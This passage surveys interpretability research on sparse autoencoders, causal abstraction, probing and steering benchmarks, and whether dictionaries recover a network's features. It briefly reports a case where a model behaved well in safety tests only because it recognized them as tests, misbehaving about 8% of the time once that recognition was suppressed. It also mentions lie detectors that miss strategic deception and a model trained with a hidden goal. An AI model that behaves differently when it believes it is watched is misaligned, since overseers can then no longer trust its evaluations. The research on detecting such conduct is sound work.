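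The results for language models were more striking. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot be using the algorithm. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

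Probing had the same problem years earlier. A powerful enough probe can learn a task on its own instead of revealing what the network has learned, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues show that the choice of map creates the same problem for interchange interventions, which had seemed to avoid it by testing causes instead of correlations.

### Restricting the maps, testing on new inputs and fixing the grain

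The most common reply is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. They used six vectors and two algorithms that always give the same answer. In words, the algorithms are:

- "the first pair matches and the second pair matches, or the second pair matches and the third pair matches"
- "the second pair matches, and the first pair or the third pair matches"

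The researchers trained one network to use the longer algorithm and another to use the shorter one. From the second layer on, linear maps aligned each network perfectly with the algorithm it had learned. Accuracy for the other algorithm was only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With flexible maps, these differences almost vanished.

The experiment favours linear maps, because training forced the networks to keep each variable in its own group of neurons. A network that stored a variable in a curved form might fail the linear test even though it used the variable. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot formalise the intuition. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher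 than the model, so even these maps may partly learn the task themselves.

Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, flexible maps no longer worked on the model with random weights but still worked perfectly on the trained model, where linear maps did reasonably well. This is the most encouraging result for causal abstraction, because it distinguishes a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't, and does so without assuming that features are linear. However, it comes from one task and one model size, and a harder test might be needed to distinguish between two algorithms that a network could plausibly use.

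Fixing the grain rules out the three wrong algorithms for the network that adds three numbers at once. Neither safeguard does, since all three pass with simple maps and on any input. If a researcher swaps only the neuron for a, the answer is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. An algorithm with separate variables for a and b predicts this correctly, but one in which a + b is a single variable makes no prediction about the swap. Splitting a + b therefore improves the explanation, so the sum fails the position paper's test for a single variable. The same argument rules out b + c and a + c.

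A researcher who cares only about the effect of changing both numbers could use a coarser description, in which a + b would be an acceptable variable. The three algorithms then predict the effects of different swaps, and they conflict only if read as claims about the order in which the network adds.

Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. A researcher could accept any explanation that helps predict or control the network's behaviour. Those who want a single explanation could require it to pass several independent kinds of test.

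### Features that are not steps in the computation

Some researchers think features can be useful even if the network does not compute with them. Suppose the email network computes with two variables, whether the writer is angry and whether the complaint is about delivery or billing. Someone could instead describe it with four features: angry about delivery, calm about delivery, angry about billing and calm about billing. Only one of the four is active at a time, so a sparse autoencoder might well learn them instead of the two variables.

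The four features divide the network's inputs into groups that it treats alike, although they are not variables in its algorithm. This grouping is enough for some kinds of checking. Software testers similarly divide the possible inputs into classes and test a few from each, without examining every step of the program. At the extreme, a separate feature for each input can be the right description of something a network has memorized, such as celebrities' birthdays.

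A description by groups is less reliable on new kinds of input. If the company starts receiving angry emails about refunds, the list of four groups has no entry for them. A researcher who knows that anger is a separate variable can at least predict how the network will respond to the anger. Researchers who want to predict a network's behavior in unfamiliar situations therefore have the strongest reason to look for the variables it computes with.

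Finding those variables is difficult even in toy networks. Researchers studying a small network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) first described one of its layers as multiplying waves together. They later suggested that the layer did this by approximating squares, and finally found that it was approximating an integral. Large networks may not have a single underlying algorithm to find. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling their components a network's true mechanisms assumes that networks beyond toy examples have such mechanisms.

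## The case for choosing features by purpose

On the pragmatic view, no way of splitting activations into features is privileged, and researchers should judge features by what they can detect, change or discover with them. If a large network has no single algorithm behind its behaviour, nobody can say which features are really its own, but researchers can still tell which ones help to catch a harmful request or correct a mistake.

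Every other standard leaves some choice to the researcher. Natural latents depend on how someone divides the observations, disentangled features depend on a list of factors, and causal tests depend on the level of detail. Pragmatists make these choices by asking what the features are for. A company that wants a manager to read every angry complaint about delivery needs one feature for that combination. If it wants to know whether the network treats angry customers worse than calm ones, it needs a feature for anger alone. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

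Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team adopted this view. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. They came to think this had taught them little, because nobody could say what a smaller but non-zero error meant for their goals. They now recommend trying the simplest methods first and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are present-day stand-ins for a longer-term goal.

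One example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, but only because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The researchers did not need to know whether the direction was one of the network's own variables.

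### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, a member of the Google DeepMind team, criticized a view at the opposite extreme, the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's whole computation operates on linearly represented features and that people can understand each feature on its own. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the network, and someone could check its safety by going through the list. Smith suspected that few researchers would defend the hypothesis outright, but that much of their work relied on it.

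One of Smith's objections is that concepts have no fixed size. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, so a catalogue of concepts can always grow. Smith compares this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own name and so cannot understand what a number system is for.

Some variables also make no sense in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that made the counter high would probably not work out its role.

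The most far-reaching objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can behave as if it knew something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, and record the choice in a variable without storing the reason. A bacterium behaves as if it aimed to reproduce, though nothing inside it represents that aim. If an AI system pursued a goal in this way, a complete list of its features would not include the goal.

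The chess program shows that this is possible but not that language models work this way. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Smith also accepts that networks represent many simple properties as directions, and thinks it is worth looking for variables that play a causal role. The argument therefore counts against a complete catalogue of features. The pragmatists' claim that no set of features is privileged is stronger and needs separate support.

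### Usefulness as evidence of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat usefulness as a reason to believe an explanation, rather than as a replacement for truth. They start from a case in which two research groups gave explanations of the same network that both looked valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, they collect explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The virtues come from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

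- Bayesian: the explanation makes the observed data probable, makes sharp predictions and connects separate observations.
- Kuhnian, after Thomas Kuhn: it is consistent, simple and fruitful, meaning that it also fits data nobody had when they proposed it.
- Deutschian, after David Deutsch: it makes testable predictions and is hard to vary.
- Nomological: it appeals to general laws.

Each virtue has a mathematical definition. For two observations, the extent to which an explanation E connects them is

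log₂ [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) P(x₂ | E))]

The two postcards share a language, and explanation E includes this fact. Under E, the chance of "chat" on the first and "chien" on the second is 1/8. Each word alone has a chance of 1/4, so if the cards were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. E scores one bit because 1/8 is twice 1/16. An explanation in which the cards are unrelated scores zero.

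An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log₂ P(data | E) − complexity of E

Suppose a researcher labels a latent "French", and adding "or German about chemistry" would make the label 20 bits longer. If the short label loses 4 bits of accuracy on each German chemistry passage, the longer label is better only when there are at least six such passages.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, and count success on a practical task as one kind of fruitfulness. So a useful feature gets some credit as an explanation, but it can still do poorly on the other criteria. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they add that a faithful explanation must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its output. By that standard, the direction that Anthropic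 subtracted could be a poor explanation even if it is an excellent tool.

### Feature dictionaries built from labels

Experiments can test whether sparse autoencoders provide good tools. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compared them with dictionaries built for one task. In that task, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". An earlier analysis had found that the network relies on three attributes: who receives the object, who gives it and whose name comes first.

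A supervised feature dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "Mary receives" is the average activation over sentences in which Mary receives the object, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then approximately

overall average + recipient + giver + order

To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction and added Anna's. They then checked whether the network predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a real sentence about Anna.

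For the autoencoders, they removed one latent and added another. They also measured how much of the activation the edit replaced. An autoencoder with about 100,000 latents could have a separate latent for every combination of recipient, giver and order. Swapping that latent would change the recipient but also overwrite the giver and the order, so it would not show that the autoencoder had separated the three.

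The original autoencoders were much worse at these edits than the supervised dictionary, though their reconstructions preserved the network's ability to do the task. TopK autoencoders came close to the supervised dictionary, as did gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent is on and how large it is. They did best when the researchers could pick the most effective latents for each edit, regardless of what those latents meant.

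All of these autoencoders were trained only on sentences of this one type. An autoencoder of the original design trained on ordinary web text did worse at both reconstruction and editing. The good results therefore depended on choosing the task in advance. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that they imposed the three attributes themselves, so an autoencoder could score lower just because it split the task differently.

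### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a much broader comparison, with 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without.

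The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. In the steering test, another language model gave each output three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero.

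| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a few added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
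| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled examples to choose latents raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the failure therefore came from poor descriptions rather than from the latents. The detection test may also have been easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Better detection did not help with steering, and the linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. These scores cover one concept at a time.

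Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches in each run, and chose a steering strength for each. The selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Very sparse autoencoders had no clear advantage over less sparse ones.

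The reply shows that some latents steer well and that good labels matter. However, Wu and colleagues fixed their 500 concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found a good latent. A concept that someone needs to steer towards may not be among those kept. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, which suggests that the concepts were easier, although this does not explain the whole improvement.

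### Probing with few or faulty examples

Sparse autoencoders might still help a probe when labelled data is scarce or unreliable, because the probe could choose among a few meaningful latents instead of thousands of arbitrary coordinates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 data sets, with tasks such as recognizing basketball players' names and telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and compared these probes with five standard methods that used the activations directly.

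The study picked the method that did best on validation data, as a researcher would, and then measured its score on new data. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score when data was plentiful, and gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with one standard method, autoencoder probes also did worse when some labels were wrong. Overall, they beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the data sets. Among the autoencoders, those with more active latents made better probes, the opposite of what the case for sparsity would suggest.

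One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description did not indicate this limit.

An unfair comparison can make autoencoders look better. When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder probes use every token of a text but limited the standard methods to the last token, the autoencoder probes outperformed the standard methods on 19.6% of data sets. This fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could also use every token. They caution, however, that even a network's true features might give probes only a small advantage. Poor probing results are therefore much stronger evidence against autoencoders as detection tools than against the claim that their latents are real features.

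### Finding concepts nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that these experiments test autoencoders on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, researchers already have a concept to act on, whereas in discovery they have a question and are looking for the concept that answers it.

For example, a newspaper may want to know what makes people click on headlines. Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the latents that best predict clicks and have a language model describe them. If one description is "expresses surprise", the hypothesis is that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Someone can then test it by labelling headlines for surprise without using the autoencoder. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic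 models or asking a language model, and people rated them more helpful.

An unreliable latent can still be useful for discovery because it only suggests a hypothesis, which a later test will check. A latent that misses 40% of surprising headlines may still suggest a correct hypothesis. That miss rate would be too high for detecting harmful requests.

The same approach can reveal how a network works. Researchers at Anthropic had a language model continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. They didn't have to guess the word beforehand to find this feature. The model then ended the line with "rabbit", and further interventions confirmed that it had planned the rhyme.

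Google DeepMind similarly concluded that autoencoders are a powerful tool for discovery, but that a researcher with a clear target does better to build a data set for it. The team still reduced its work on autoencoders because it did not think they were useful enough to justify the field's investment. Peng and colleagues concede that someone could agree with their distinction and still see little reason to invest more in autoencoders, if that person thinks the most important problems involve known concepts.

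### What purpose-built features can miss

The cost of labels is no longer much of an obstacle, since each set of 144 examples in AxBench cost less than a cent. But someone still has to think of a concept before training a probe or supervised dictionary to find it, as with "my" and "your" discs in the Othello network. Autoencoders reduce this need but don't remove it. As Jørgensen and Hansen note, nothing guarantees that an autoencoder's latents form a complete list, so a concept missing from the dictionary may still be in the network.

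Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in a well-known collection of sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a standard probe trained on the faulty labels. Once the researchers knew what to look for, however, they could also find the problem with the standard probe.

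A feature that succeeds at one task may fail at another, as the linear probe did in AxBench and the "living room" latent did in French. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team also says most interpretability methods struggle with long reasoning and with models that act in complex environments, neither of which short-text benchmarks cover.

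A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict the uses of the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin, for instance, could not have justified their work by naming its applications in advance. Google DeepMind allows curiosity-driven research but recommends spending no more than about two weeks on it before looking for a task to check the results. The task can be a test of understanding. In one such test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal had to find it.

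As the tasks become more varied, the pragmatic standard becomes more like asking what the network computes with, because a feature that relies on a coincidence, such as the text being in English, will fail at some of the tasks.

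## Does a network have one best set of features?

Researchers can test the pragmatists' claim that no set of features is privileged. If a network has one best set and sparse autoencoders can find it, then autoencoders trained separately on that network should learn the same dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call this best set canonical in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, meaning that it is unique and complete and that its features have no smaller parts.

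If two dictionaries trained on the same network contain different features, the network may have no single best set, or training may have failed to find it. Finding the same features repeatedly doesn't prove that they are the best set either. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time on the same data, but it can't recover features in superposition.

### Matching two dictionaries

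Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Many studies count a pair as a match at 0.7 or above, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is well above what chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given latent would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16.

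A one-to-one comparison gives every latent a different partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. A many-to-one comparison matches every latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if that neighbour already has a match. If one dictionary has two nearly identical latents for "cat" and the other has one, the many-to-one rule matches both duplicates to it, but the one-to-one rule matches only one. The choice seems to matter little in practice, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got nearly the same set of matched latents with both rules.

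How researchers summarize the matches matters more. If half of the pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average similarity is 0.8, but only 50% of latents have a match at the 0.7 threshold.

### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights.

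Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if both directions matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

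They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the country-name latent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a network truly uses.

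Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries trained on language-model activations. They also built artificial data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. Given the right dictionary size and number of active latents, TopK autoencoders recovered these directions with a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the original design.

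The figures of 0.80 and 42% are compatible because the first is an average similarity and the second is the share of latents above a threshold. Even with an average of 0.80, a large group of latents may not have reappeared.

Even with a reproducible dictionary, different encoders can produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents. For example, if a dictionary contains "cat", "car" and "cat-and-car", one encoder can represent a cat and a car together with the first two latents, and another can use only the third.

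They measured the effect on Pythia 160M using TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 40 active at a time. The average similarity between the dictionaries was 0.81, but of the latents active in either autoencoder on a given input, only 40% were active in both. The autoencoders therefore shared about 23 of their 40 active latents, so two researchers using different autoencoders to list the active features for the same word would disagree on about 17 of them.

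### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also have to choose a dictionary size, and the latents change with it. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This is called feature splitting. If latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow, there may be no smallest units to find.

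Leask and colleagues studied the effect of autoencoder size with a method they call stitching. They insert a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

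They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest one. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smallest autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such unmatched latents to the smallest autoencoder tended to reduce its error, so it was incomplete. This is weak evidence against a canonical set of features, because anyone who believes that a network has many features would expect a small autoencoder to miss some.

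Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues suggest that these latents are combinations, such as "blue square", which the pressure for sparsity favours as it does "the in physics".

They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

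These parts resemble the latents of a smaller autoencoder, which suggests that larger dictionaries contain many combinations of such parts. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary directions. The other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists, so the experiment doesn't show that "Einstein" is only a combination of these parts.

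### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

A latent that does not reappear may be an accident of training, or it may be one of several ways to describe something that every autoencoder captures. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7.

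The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but few latents were close to this average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The 75% average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% partly because a match here required only the decoder directions to agree. The two studies also used different models, layers and dictionary sizes.

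Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. They did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, such as word fragments, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

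Individual unstable latents did not reappear, but the space they spanned did. The main directions of the unstable set in one autoencoder approximated the unstable set in another almost as well as they approximated the set they came from.

An artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. Eighty of the features point in all directions, and the other 20 lie in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every autoencoder, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails and many different dictionaries describe the plane equally well. A curved representation could cause similar instability.

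GPT-2 is a much less clear case than the plane. By the researchers' measure, its unstable directions effectively filled 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A shared space of more than 450 dimensions leaves a lot undetermined. Gerasimov and colleagues say their example shows one possible mechanism, and they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

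The autoencoder's design also affected stability. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents rather than the number for each input.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
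| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The original design was by far the most stable but reconstructed activations least accurately. JumpReLU matched the accuracy of TopK with 80 active latents and had a third as many unstable latents, so more accurate reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, but descriptions of the latents could still score well. Testing for stability can therefore reveal a problem that description scores don't show.

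### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a network could have one best set of features even though autoencoders disagree. They start from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation f(x) is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions out of a total of M, with non-negative values:

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the directions, and z(x) is the sparse code for input x. The directions must also satisfy

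‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some positive constant γ and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This is a stronger version of the spark condition. It guarantees that two clearly different sparse codes never produce nearly the same activation.

The researchers call these features atoms and prove that they are unique in a strong sense. The theorem assumes that every possible set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, with enough variety in their values. It compares A with rival dictionaries that describe every activation exactly and meet the same condition on their directions:

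- No rival can use fewer than K active latents per input.
- A rival with M directions and at most K active must be A itself, apart from the order.
- A rival with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs.

For example, if a dictionary has a latent for "cat-and-car" instead of "cat", representing a cat alone takes two latents ("cat-and-car" plus "no car") rather than one.

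The proof extends the earlier argument about intersecting planes. A rival has only finitely many sets of latents to describe the space spanned by any K atoms, so a single set must cover the whole space. If fewer than 2K latents are always enough, a counting argument shows that the rival has a separate latent for every atom, so it cannot be smaller than A.

The assumptions are demanding. No real autoencoder reconstructs activations exactly, and few texts combine dozens of unrelated subjects. The condition on the directions, like the spark condition, excludes any dictionary that contains "cat", "car" and "cat-and-car" together, if two or more latents can be active. Such dictionaries cause much of the ambiguity in sparse codes. The theorem shows that the atoms are unique among dictionaries without this redundancy, but it doesn't show that a network's own features lack it. The researchers note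 that the theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist, and that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

### From atoms to autoencoders

A real dictionary probably has far fewer latents than the network has atoms. The recovery principle, the theory's main result, says which atoms such a dictionary will contain. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

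pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

for some constant C. The dictionary must allow K active latents and have an error close to the lowest possible for its size. The data must also be varied enough that no atom always appears with another. In that case, leaving out a common atom costs too much accuracy, so a small dictionary contains the most common atoms and a larger one adds rarer ones.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 32 times larger raises that number less than sixfold. The researchers' simulations recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

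Hierarchies need a separate theorem, because every bird is an animal and "bird" therefore never appears without "animal". Suppose the values of the two features are z₁ for "animal" and z₂ for "bird", with directions a₁ and a₂. For any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, but the direction for "bird" differs. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a large enough dictionary has latents that are active on the right inputs. This does not contradict Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary never has a latent active only alongside another, because that result concerns the L1 penalty.

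The theory also offers an explanation of feature splitting. Suppose a network represents a dog as "pet" plus "dog" and a cat as "pet" plus "cat". A dictionary with one latent will learn something close to "pet". With two latents, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The general "pet" latent should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and return when it grows further.

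### Testing three predictions

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn each text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have matches in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing when latents were active, instead of their directions, gave 60% and 66%. Common latents were more likely to persist, as predicted. When the researchers grouped the texts with k-means, a standard clustering method, the groups only became narrower as their number grew, so not every method produces persistence.

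Another prediction is that autoencoders trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal components. This is good evidence that the latents depend less on the choice of data than principal components do, but principal components are a weak baseline.

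The last prediction is that large dictionaries will contain both general and specific features. The researchers tested this on three hierarchies, covering the first letters of words, places and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, average recovery was best with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

They also found cases where a general latent disappeared and returned. With 512 latents, one latent responded to 96% of the inputs beginning with "ab", 88% of those beginning with "ap", and most others beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, these figures fell to 24% and 34% because separate latents had taken over "ab" and "ap". With 131,072 latents, a general latent for "a" responded to 95% of the "ab" inputs and 93% of the "ap" inputs.

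However, the researchers also raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When they gave the small dictionaries as many active latents as the large ones, the general latent no longer disappeared. The loss may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents rather than from dictionary size.

These results make the atomic theory plausible for embedding models. Most of the evidence of instability comes from the residual stream of ordinary language models, which the researchers leave to future work.

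### More data and more constraints

More training data makes dictionaries more alike, even after reconstruction has almost stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's standard was 2%, 17% and 29%, respectively. For the original ReLU design, it was 28%, 41% and 47%. Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to that with 500 million, so an autoencoder can reconstruct well and still have latents that would change with more data.

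Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of possible positions, this would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same weights, which can make dictionaries look more alike than independent training would. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) say that shared starting weights explain the stability other researchers had reported for archetypal autoencoders, which restrict dictionary directions to mixtures of data points.

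More data doesn't remove all the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in their TopK autoencoders levelled off at about 8%.

Brzozowski and Chung changed the training method. They noticed that many latents have an encoder direction almost unrelated to their decoder direction, so they forced the dot product of the two to equal 1 for every latent. On Gemma 2 2B, this constraint made dictionaries trained with different seeds more alike and generally improved reconstruction.

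*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights. In TopK autoencoders trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the penalty raised the share of active latents common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But it switched off most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents active in one case. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

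Nelson and colleagues allowed latents to take negative values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. On Pythia 160M, this raised the overlap between active latents from 40% to 63% but made reconstruction slightly worse. They also tried an encoder that refines its code in several steps. On artificial data it gave almost identical codes in every run, but on Pythia the overlap fell to 38%. A method that recovers known directions in artificial data may therefore fail on a real network.

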